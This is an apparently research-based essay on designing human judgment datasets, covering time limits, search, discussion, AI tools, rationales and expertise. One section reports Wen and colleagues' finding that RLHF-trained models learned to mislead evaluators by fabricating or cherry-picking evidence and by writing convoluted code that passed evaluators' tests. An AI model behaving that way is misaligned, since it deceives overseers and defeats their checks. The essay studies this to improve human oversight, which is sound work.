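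Lack of time also pushes errors in one direction. An examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal must by law grant the patent, so examiners with too little time grant more patents. Other tasks have similar defaults. A fact-checker who finds nothing wrong with a claim may call it true, and a reviewer who finds no bug may approve the program. If time is too short, collecting more judgments won't average out the errors, because everybody errs in the same direction. Letting annotators report that they ran out of time would help.

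### Three minutes to check a persuasive answer

AI developers face the same problem when people check their models' outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In the QuALITY task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers each had three minutes to decide between two possible answers. In the APPS task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience each had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run their own tests.

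The table gives false positive rates, meaning how often evaluators approved a wrong output. The rows differ in task and in the reward the researchers used for training.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
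| APPS, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The rises are 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, though the paper's summary gives them as percentages. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs on both tasks. The models hardly improved at the tasks. On QuALITY they learned to invent or select evidence more convincingly, and on APPS they wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators thought of.

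The time limits may explain some of the errors, but Wen and colleagues never varied them, so their experiment can't show how many more errors people would have caught in half an hour. The QuALITY passages were about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which is well over 3,000 words, so nobody could read one properly in three minutes. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY and about nine of their ten minutes on APPS. The QuALITY answer key gives some reason to think more time would help, because it came from people who read without a time limit, but those people did not have a model arguing for the wrong answer.

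In the first row's study, the reward model learned from evaluators who had no time limit, but the resulting language model still misled people as much as the one trained on chatbot preferences. The unhurried judgments may have contained errors, or the reward model may have reproduced them inaccurately. When the researchers rewarded models directly for correct answers, the models misled people far less often. Unhurried judgments can improve the data a reward model learns from, but people who check the finished system's outputs will also need time.

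The models in this experiment were small and are now badly out of date, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. But newer models can write longer and more polished arguments, so checking one properly in three minutes has probably not become easier.

### When more thinking could make things worse

Some psychologists doubt that thinking leads people towards the truth. On one account of motivated reasoning, people use deliberation to defend what they already believe, especially when their political identity is at stake. Bago and colleagues describe the main evidence, much of it from Dan Kahan and his collaborators. People who are good with numbers are more divided along party lines over climate change and gun control than people who are not. If they are more divided because they reason more, giving everybody extra time would make a dataset of political judgments more partisan.

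These findings mostly compare different kinds of people, so they have the same weakness as comparisons between fast and slow annotators. Numerate people, for instance, may follow politics more or less closely than others. The headline experiment instead varied how much people thought, and found no increase in partisanship. People were readier to believe headlines that suited their side, but this preference was about as strong in their first answers as in their final ones (estimated change 0.004, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.17). The correction of false headlines was also similar for both sides.

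That is a good reply for headlines, but it doesn't cover a day of research. Participants could only think about whether a headline was plausible. Someone with a day and a search engine can look for sources that agree with her and stop when she has found enough. The participants were also online workers who believed few of the false headlines to begin with, so the experiment may have missed the people most likely to persuade themselves of something false. A designer who plans to collect political judgments that take hours should ask judges about their political views and check whether the two sides disagree more as they spend more time.

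Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler raised a different objection in 1991. They had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Some students first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with those of trained tasters than the other students' ratings did. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then change their preferences to fit.

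The jam experiment is weak evidence against longer time limits. It compared students who had to analyse their reasons with students who did not, and it was not designed to measure the effect of more time. The trained tasters' ratings are also a debatable standard, since a student who likes a different jam has not made a mistake. And students can learn most of what there is to know about a jam from one spoonful, while the evidence in a patent application or a long passage takes time to find.

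The objection is stronger against written rationales, at least for questions of taste. Asking annotators for reasons might change their judgments of stories or music. The designer can easily test this by asking a random half of the annotators for their reasons before they answer and the other half afterwards, then comparing the answers.

### Choosing limits and logging time

How much time is enough depends on the task, so a designer needs to run a pilot study, giving annotators randomly chosen time limits and plotting accuracy against them. Suppose accuracy is 58% with one minute, 66% with five, 74% with twenty and 76% with an hour. Going from twenty minutes to an hour can triple the cost of an answer for two more percentage points, so twenty minutes is a sensible limit for most of the data. Collecting a small share of judgments with the hour limit would show whether the extra time still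 adds little accuracy as the questions change. Separate curves for different kinds of question are also useful, since the average can hide that some need an hour and others ten seconds.

The designer should plot both accuracy and squared error against the time limit, since extra time can make people overconfident, as it did in the 2018 pilot. Where no answer key exists, the designer can plot how many people change their answer between one limit and the next. A flat curve then means only that people have settled on an answer, which may be false.

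Asking the same person at several points, as the 2018 project did at its three stages, shows when she changed her mind and requires fewer people than asking a different group each time. Because giving early answers can make later ones worse, some annotators should answer only at the end. If their answers are clearly better than the final answers of those asked repeatedly, the repeated questions are doing harm.

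Annotators should also be free to stop early. Forcing someone to sit out an hour on a question she settled in four minutes mostly produces boredom, and the early stop is itself useful information. Payment by the item gives people another reason to stop, though, so an early finish doesn't prove that they had nothing left to check. For each answer, the log should contain:

- the time allowed, and whether the designer assigned it at random;
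- the time used, from when the question appears to when the annotator submits an answer;
- active time and idle time, with the rule that separates them;
- whether the annotator stopped early or ran out of time.

Annotators may still be working during time that a program can count as idle. Someone who hasn't touched the keyboard or mouse may be thinking about the answer, and someone who has switched to another window may be reading a source. Publishing active and idle time separately is therefore safer than subtracting idle time from the total and discarding it. If many people run out of time, as the QuALITY evaluators did, the limit is probably too short.

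*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is a good example of how to report time. Seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models and answered six questions about each pair. The researchers timed every comparison. The median was 5.2 minutes, but individual readers' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The researchers also plotted each reader's times in order, to check whether anyone sped up from fatigue, and asked the readers afterwards whether they had been tired. Three said they had, and one of those three thought it would have changed their answers.

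The fastest reader, who took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories, is a difficult case. A pair ran to about 900 words, so that pace means reading 500 words a minute with no time left for the questions. The researchers kept this reader's answers because the reader was an English major and a professional reader, and worked at a steady pace throughout. Removing the reader changed the overall results by 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing some of the slower readers.

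The last of these reasons is weak, because removing a random clicker would also change the overall result very little. Across all seven readers, the stories from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, won 55% of the votes. Someone who clicked at random would choose each model about half the time, so removing them would typically move that figure by only a point or so. This reader's choices are more reassuring. In one set of 20 pairs, the reader preferred the GPT-5 story to the one by the older GPT-4o 80% of the time, which random clicking would produce less than once in a hundred tries. The preference was real, although it might rest on features of style that a reader can notice while skimming. Because the researchers reported the times, anyone who finds 108 seconds too short can treat this reader's answers as fast judgments.

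## Evidence, discussion and AI help: what judges may use and what should be recorded

An annotator with an hour but nothing to consult can do little more than reread the question and search her memory. Evidence, discussion and tools can improve her answer, but they also make it harder to tell whose judgment the dataset contains. The designer therefore has to decide what to allow and record what people used.

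### Documents and search

Access to documents changes what a judge does with extra time. The 2018 volunteers had no documents, so they could only recall and calculate when answering Fermi questions. A judge with a search engine can find the size of Canada in seconds, and the difficult part is deciding which source to trust and when to stop looking.

Judges who search for a politician's statement may also find PolitiFact's ruling on it and copy that instead of deliberating. The 2018 volunteers scored too poorly for many of them to have done this. A designer can block the fact-checker's site, choose claims that nobody has ruled on yet, or at least log which pages judges open.

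Researchers can give all judges the same documents instead of letting them search freely. Differences between judges then can't come from different sources, and a later researcher can give the same packet to new judges. Free search is harder to repeat because web pages change. Search engines also now often put an AI-written summary above the results, so a judge who searches may get AI help without asking for it. But a fixed packet removes the work of finding evidence, which is a large part of a patent examiner's job. If finding evidence is part of the task, it seems best to allow free search and save a copy of every page the judge opens.

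Unrestricted web search does not make judges reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to check answers that an AI agent had found by browsing the web. The judges could browse freely, and many redid the task themselves. The judges still got a quarter of their verdicts wrong. Several found it hard to tell whether the agent had missed something. One could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

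Everyone in this study had a browser, so the study can't show how much the browser helped. A designer could measure that by allowing search on a random half of each judge's questions and keeping the time limit the same.

### Talking to other judges

Discussion can give a judge facts and arguments she would not have found alone. It can also show that two people have been answering different questions. In the experiments for *Judgment Sieve* (2023), annotators who had rated the same item met in an online chat room. One item, rated for toxicity, was a comment that told somebody to look something up on Google, since "You are an adult. lol." The interface displayed the annotators' ratings on a shared scale, and their task was to find out why they disagreed, resolve the disagreement and propose a guideline for similar items. Such a guideline is useful if one person counts sarcasm as toxic and another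 doesn't.

The same set-up pressures people to agree. They see each other's ratings before they hear any reasons, their task is to remove the difference, and a lone dissenter can finish sooner by giving in.

Conformity is costly because several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the designer has paid five people for one opinion. For numerical ratings, the loss depends on the correlation ρ between the judges' errors:

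effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the average rating is about as reliable as the average of 1.7 independent ones.

Discussion might still be worth this loss if people learned from it. *Cicero* (2018) tested whether they do. Some workers argued about their answers with others, some only reconsidered them, and some did neither. All then answered new questions alone. In identifying relations in sentences, those who had argued got 73.9% of the new questions right, compared with 69.3% for those who had only reconsidered and 66.7% for those who had done neither. In a word-association game, the figures were 52.0% with discussion and 46.7% without.

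These differences were not statistically significant, and the test had only four new questions for the first task and one for the game. It also measured what people carried over to new questions, and discussion may help more with the question being discussed. The group that only reconsidered is the most useful part of the design to copy. It scored 2.6 points higher than the group that did neither, so part of the apparent benefit of discussion may come from reconsidering.

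To tell learning from conformity, the designer should collect a private answer from each judge before and after the discussion. Where an answer key exists, she can count how often judges moved towards the majority when it was right and when it was wrong. If they moved about as often in both cases, they were probably conforming. Without a key, she can ask judges who changed their minds which argument persuaded them. She should also record who talked to whom, so that nobody later treats five answers from one chat room as five independent opinions. Since a first answer can anchor the second, as Bago and colleagues found with headlines, a few groups should discuss the question without answering it first.

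### AI tools that organise the comparison

An AI tool can organise the material and leave the verdict to the judge. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that does this for people comparing two chatbot answers. A language model splits each answer into single claims, so a sentence about someone who "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and one about directing. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers.

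Shi and colleagues tested DxHF on 160 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Each person judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five in an ordinary side-by-side view. Participants' choices matched the answer key 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, but they took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Excluding people who reported full certainty increased the accuracy gain to 6.4 points.

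The improvement is hard to interpret because the answer key consists of other annotators' choices, taken from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of the dataset's pairs. People using DxHF may have judged better, or they may only have come closer to an ordinary annotator's taste. The test also used only ten pairs, after Shi and colleagues had removed questions that require professional knowledge.

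Splitting a text into claims has another drawback for deliberative judgments. Shi and colleagues consider it a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence. A legal argument can consist entirely of true claims and still fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from them, and a judge who reads the claims one by one may miss this.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a different interface in the study of web-browsing agents. The interface listed each task's requirements, marked as met, unclear or contradicted, along with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. Each of the 12 judges checked four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary log of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in their paper.

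| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when approving a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Judges approved the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the ordinary log, although they found the errors they did catch about 40 seconds sooner. The change in their confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, judges who approved a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who approved a right one, so a designer could have sent the doubtful cases to someone else. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

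The green check marks may partly explain the rise in confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a check mark. There were only 11 wrong approvals in each condition, so the rise could be much smaller or larger than it looks (the 95% interval for the standardised effect runs from 0.01 to 1.88). Still, anyone who adds an AI tool to an annotation interface should measure people's confidence in their wrong answers as well as their accuracy.

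### Judges who use AI in secret

Annotators can also open a chatbot in another window without telling anyone. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried to measure how often this happens. In July and August 2025 they ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people, and logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected a participant of using a language model in any of three cases:

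- The participant copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.
- The participant pasted text at least once for every open-ended question.
- The participant admitted to using AI.

In the standard five-minute version, this method flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk (83.7%), the site that supplied the workers for the 2018 pilot. Xu and Malkin could not confirm these suspicions. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 41 may have been a few people using several accounts. Xu and Malkin also cite an estimate of 33–46% for Mechanical Turk workers who summarised texts, and a survey in which 34% of participants admitted to using a language model.

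Asking people whether they used AI is unreliable. The method flagged five people across the three Prolific groups, and all five denied using AI. Two human raters who read the answers were fairly good at spotting suspicious ones, but they passed 11 participants whom the logs had flagged and suspected six whom the logs had not.

The suspected AI users took longer than everyone else, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference could be due to chance. Many researchers expect AI users to be faster. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Checking for fast completion may identify careless workers, but it would miss someone who spends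 ten minutes copying text between a chatbot and a form.

AI-written answers are a serious problem for a dataset of deliberative judgments, because a designer who keeps slow, long and detailed answers in the hope of selecting for careful thought could end up favoring AI-written ones. On one typical question, the suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and four separate themes, while the others had a median of 12 words and one theme.

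Measures to prevent AI use work only partly. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none was flagged for using it, compared with four in the comparison group. That difference could easily be chance. They also disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of these people may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

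All of these methods check for AI-written text, but preference data typically consists of clicks. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks "A" pastes nothing into the form. The 8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Prolific workers let a chatbot choose for them. Agents that fill in web forms by themselves were not yet widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data, and none of their participants used one. When Xu and Malkin later tried several, the agents often said they were AI and declined to answer, but a designer can't rely on this.

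### Why secrecy matters, and what open AI help can add

If an annotator secretly submits a chatbot's verdict as her own, the dataset lists her qualifications, time spent and past accuracy next to an opinion she didn't form. If ten annotators consult the same model, their agreement may look like strong evidence when it is one model's opinion repeated ten times. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI answers were closer to each other in meaning than the rest were (an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35, where 1 means identical).

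The damage is greatest when the dataset is meant to test AI systems. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people notice a model's mistakes, but those people ask the same model to check its work. Without realizing it, the developer has then measured whether the model detects its own mistakes.

Open use of AI avoids most of this. A model can translate a source, find the relevant page in a long report or check arithmetic, and the judge can verify the result. Velutharambath and colleagues are less concerned about AI use in factual tasks, where people look things up, than in studies of authentic human judgment. Whether to allow AI depends on the dataset's purpose. Banning it would make the judgments less realistic every year if the aim is to learn what people conclude with the best available help. But if the judgments are supposed to be an independent check on AI, at least some have to come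 from people working without it.

A paired design can serve both purposes. The judge answers first without AI, then again with access to a model inside the annotation interface. The log records her prompts, the model's replies and the exact model version. Building in the model also removes one reason to use another tool secretly, since the judge no longer has to leave the page for help. This design can't guarantee that the first answer was unaided, so for the most important judgments a designer may have to have judges work in a supervised room.

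### What a process record costs

A record of how a judge reached her judgment can include the pages she opened, her drafts and provisional answers, a written rationale, or a recording of her thinking aloud. The first two take almost none of her time, because software collects them while she works. A search log can show that she opened the source that settles a question before answering it, although she may not have read it. Saved drafts can show when she changed her mind, and whether her text was added sentence by sentence or all at once.

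Explaining a judgment takes far longer than making it. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professional annotators make 4,200 comparisons of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF while software logged every click and scroll. The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they read the conversation, compared the answers and reached a decision. A judgment took 56 to 57 seconds on average, and the spoken explanation took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. The whole dataset took about 66 hours of judging and 341 hours of explaining.

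He and colleagues tested how useful these records were by giving a language model a few examples of one annotator's judgments and asking it to predict that person's other choices. Adding the spoken explanations to the judgments raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on harmlessness questions and 3.6 points on helpfulness questions, while adding the click logs lowered it on both. The logs were very raw and included the coordinates of mouse movements. He and colleagues think summaries, such as time spent on each passage, might work better. A list of the sources a judge consulted would probably be easier to interpret than either.

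The five-to-one ratio of explaining time to judging time should be less extreme for longer judgments, since someone who has researched a claim for an hour doesn't need five hours to explain her verdict. The ratio also raises a doubt about the explanations, because a person who talks for five minutes about a one-minute decision has time to think of reasons that played no part in it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have partly rationalised their choices.

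Asking for an explanation before or during the judgment avoids relying on memory, but it can change the judgment. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately, in a procedure called reflexive annotating. Thirty online workers first described their social identities, such as gender, class or profession. They then rated the fairness of two short texts. For each text, they named the parts of their background that seemed relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and wrote a short rationale.

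Arzberger and colleagues report that the exercise encouraged people to slow down, imagine other perspectives and admit uncertainty, and led some to change their views. These rationales contain information that a standard list of demographic facts would miss, because the same person may find her religion relevant to one text and her job relevant to another. But there was no comparison group, so the study can't show how much the exercise changed the ratings. The procedure is also slow, averaging 32 minutes per person for two ratings, and some workers found it emotionally exposing. A designer who uses it should treat it as a different way of making judgments and label the results accordingly.

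### Two hundred swapped choices

Wu tested directly whether people's explanations match their choices, using a method from psychology known as choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail a choice they had never made.

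Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and asked each of them to pick the better answer in 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them one answer on the next page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The other answer was no longer visible, and no label revealed the swap.

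Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. When people did not object, their justifications were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time.

One participant chose an answer that said Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the answer the participant had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate, and repeated the line about the brightest object.

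That example is less typical than the 91% figure might suggest. Wu had AI models sort the justifications by content, with manual checks afterwards.

| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the answer the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
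| Reasons that fit the answer the person had rejected | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected answer contained |
| Vague praise | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

People clearly defended the answer they had rejected in about a fifth of the cases. In a third of the cases, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They may have remembered why they chose it and started typing without rereading the page, in which case the rationale was honest and only the display was wrong. Nine people noticed the trick but described it only in a questionnaire afterwards. Perhaps they assumed that the website had made an error, or didn't want to hold up a paid task.

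Wu argues that silent doubts make no difference to AI training, because the system stores the label but not the doubt. That is correct if the concern is corrupted labels. But for a designer who wants to know whether rationales are sincere, inventing reasons is very different from keeping quiet about a mistake.

The participants also chose quickly between short texts they had no reason to care about. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps as they happened. Someone who has spent an hour checking a lecture's sources would presumably notice if the page reversed her verdict, but Wu didn't test such judgments.

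### What a rationale can prove

Even with these qualifications, a fluent rationale is poor evidence that a judge paid attention. Wu's participants wrote equally long justifications for choices they had made and choices they hadn't made, and a chatbot can write longer ones. A rationale also can't show that its reasons caused the judgment.

A judge's rationale can contain reasons that other people can check. If a judge writes that a lecture gives the wrong date for a treaty and names the page of the source that contradicts it, a second person can look at that page. The objection's merit doesn't depend on whether the judge thought of it before or after making up her mind. This works best for factual questions. If a reader explains that she preferred a story because of its ending, nobody can check whether that was the real reason, so rationales deserve less weight in matters of taste.

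Rationales can also expose misunderstandings. In Irving and Askell's informal debate, the lay judge misunderstood the question. A rationale of a sentence or two might have shown this to the honest debater in time to correct the misunderstanding.

A few simple changes to the page that asks for reasons can make rationales more informative. The page should display the question, all the options and the judge's own choice, so that a slip or a software error is easy to notice. It should also ask which passage mattered most and what evidence would have changed the judge's mind. The designer can then compare the passage with the search log. If a judge cites a report that she first opened after submitting her verdict, the report may support the verdict but did not influence it.

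## Expertise: who is qualified to judge, and how to show it

An annotator with an hour and a search engine may still not know enough to answer a question well. Designers therefore look for experts, a word with at least three meanings:

- An expert by credentials has a degree, a licence or years in the job.
- An expert by agreement has a good reputation among other experts, or gives the answers they would give.
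- An expert by record has answered many questions with checkable answers and was right more often than other people.

Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to verify, but they don't separate a good fire captain from a mediocre one with the same years of service. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that researchers who study professionals at work usually rely on the opinions of those professionals' peers to identify experts. A captain counts as an expert if other firefighters say that a fire would have spread less with that captain in charge. Peer opinion is a better guide than years of service, though colleagues who trained together may admire the same mistakes.

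People can also have an excellent record without credentials in the field. Slate Star Codex's review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* mentions a retired IBM programmer and a mathematics professor among the most accurate forecasters in a contest about world events, though neither job is a qualification in foreign policy.

A record of accurate judgments is good evidence of skill only if the judge's verdict can't affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease he had predicted. A manager who rates a new employee highly and then gives her the best projects has the same problem.

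### When experience produces skill

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were impressively good. They agreed that experience produces trustworthy intuition when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders also get plenty of feedback, but they can learn little from public information about where a price will go, because the price already reflects that information.

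The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A dataset designer who rejects experts for giving thin rationales might therefore reject some of the best experts.

Kahneman and Klein also expect most professionals to be skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A dataset that lists someone only as "an auditor" doesn't tell users which kinds of judgment that person is skilled at, so designers should test annotators separately on each kind of question.

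These conditions apply to intuition. Someone with a day to spend can also look things up, calculate and correct a bad hunch, so her deliberative judgments may be good in a field where her quick ones are poor. But she still relies on intuition to decide which source to trust and when to stop looking, and she can't improve those habits if she never learns when they failed. Academic referees, for example, seldom find out whether a paper they rejected was right. A designer can partly make up for this by giving experts practice questions with known answers before the main task.

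### Tetlock's experts and the forecasting contest

Tetlock ran the best-known test of how well credentialed experts predict world events. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. The project lasted almost 20 years and collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the environment, where events are too complex for anyone to learn to predict.

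The experts may not have been trying very hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that the study had no formal competition, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part. The US intelligence community later sponsored a contest from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects like oil prices and changes of leadership. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite groups each year.

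These "superforecasters" stayed accurate. Slate Star Codex reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the title in the second. This is strong evidence of skill, though luck also played a part. At that correlation, a forecaster two standard deviations above average in one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations above average in the next.

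Tetlock and colleagues say that superforecasters did not become less accurate after being selected for their high scores. Their new working conditions may have offset the expected drop, because working in teams or prediction markets improved accuracy by roughly 10% in the project's experiments. They admit that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the elite label. A designer who picks annotators by their scores should expect them to do a little worse afterwards, unless she also improves their working conditions.

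### GPQA's specialists and outsiders

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled people from outside it then tried each question. The outsiders could use the web freely and earned large bonuses for correct answers.

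The table combines figures from *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) and a post that one of GPQA's creators wrote for New York University. The specialists' time is a rough estimate from the post, which gives no measured time.

| Who answered | Time per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 25% |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | more than 35 minutes | 34% |
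| Specialists | about 15 minutes | 65% |
| Specialists, leaving out mistakes they admitted | about 15 minutes | 74% |

After more than half an hour of research, the outsiders scored only nine points above random guessing. Time and evidence did not make up for their lack of expertise on these questions. But the question writers were trying to make the questions hard to answer with a search engine, so the gap between outsiders and experts is probably much smaller on ordinary questions.

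"Correct" in this table means that a specialist gave the same answer as the specialist who wrote the question. When the two differed, GPQA's creators read the second specialist's comments and found that the specialist had admitted or described a mistake in a quarter of cases. Discounting these mistakes raises the figure from 65% to 74%. The other disagreements may come from faulty questions or from mistakes that nobody admitted.

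AI developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if most of the outsiders got it wrong and either both specialists answered it correctly or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. This selection raises the specialists' scores and lowers the outsiders', so the same people's scores on Diamond would be useless as a human baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives human scores on Diamond of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders, but the 65% comes from the whole collection, before any selection. A fair comparison needs specialists whose answers weren't used to choose the questions.

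When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, according to OpenAI, which puts the expert baseline at 70%. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. In 2026 Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first on GPQA Diamond, with 96.3%. Vals AI, whose highest listed score is 95.45%, says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the test on new models because performance has saturated. GPQA is still a good model for showing that annotators know something outsiders don't, but it can no longer show that AI systems lack that knowledge.

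### Lawyers judging the same work in two ways

Most legal work has no answer key. A strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, so even the result of a case is weak evidence of the quality of the writing. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created differences in quality by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. They then checked whether lawyers could recover the intended order.

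The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. On half of their tasks, they scored each answer against a rubric of specific criteria that other legal experts had written for that task. On the other half, they picked the better answer from each pair.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Put the intended better answer first (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

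Comparing two answers directly looks faster and better than scoring each with a rubric. Rubrics often failed to separate the answers, since both got the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria. Yang and colleagues also suggest that lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance.

The lawyers may have preferred the excellent answers partly because they were longer, as they were in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter hurt them, length accounted for about two-thirds of their original advantage over chance.

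Some of this may be good judgment, because a longer answer can contain more useful analysis, and rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers. But at the median pace, a lawyer would finish all three comparisons for a task in under six minutes, and two answers typically differed in length by about 600 words, so many of the lawyers must have been skimming. They have real credentials, but their comparisons are closer to quick judgments than to the hours of thought a partner might give an important brief.

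The lawyers also agreed with each other only moderately. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others who judged the same task and quality levels, though they usually saw different versions of the answers. The advantage of comparison over rubrics was smallest among the most senior lawyers, so a designer who can hire very experienced people should test both methods with them. Rubrics also record why one answer scored higher, which a preference alone doesn't.

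### Doctors who discuss their disagreements

Medical datasets often settle disagreements between doctors by majority vote. In 2018, a Google team led by Jonathan Krause compared majority vote with adjudication, in which specialists discuss a case until they agree. Retinal specialists separately graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, then discussed the ones on which they differed. General ophthalmologists graded the same images, and the researchers took their majority vote.

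If the adjudicated labels are right, the majority vote correctly identified only about 84% of the moderate or worse cases, giving the rest a milder label, and correctly cleared 98% of the other eyes.

Some of the improvement may come from the specialists' training rather than their discussion. The adjudicated labels were also only assumed to be correct, because nobody had a better test to compare them with. The team later tuned an algorithm on a small number of adjudicated labels and gave it sharper images, and it detected the disease considerably better. We can't tell from that result how much the labels alone contributed.

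Adjudication is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases where the first judgments disagree, plus a small random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that all the first judges made. The dataset should keep each judge's original judgment along with the final label.

### How many questions it takes to tell people apart

A measured record is the best of the three kinds of evidence, but it takes a surprising number of questions. Suppose two annotators state probabilities, and their true average squared errors are 0.10 and 0.12. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. If they answer different questions, each of them needs

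n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

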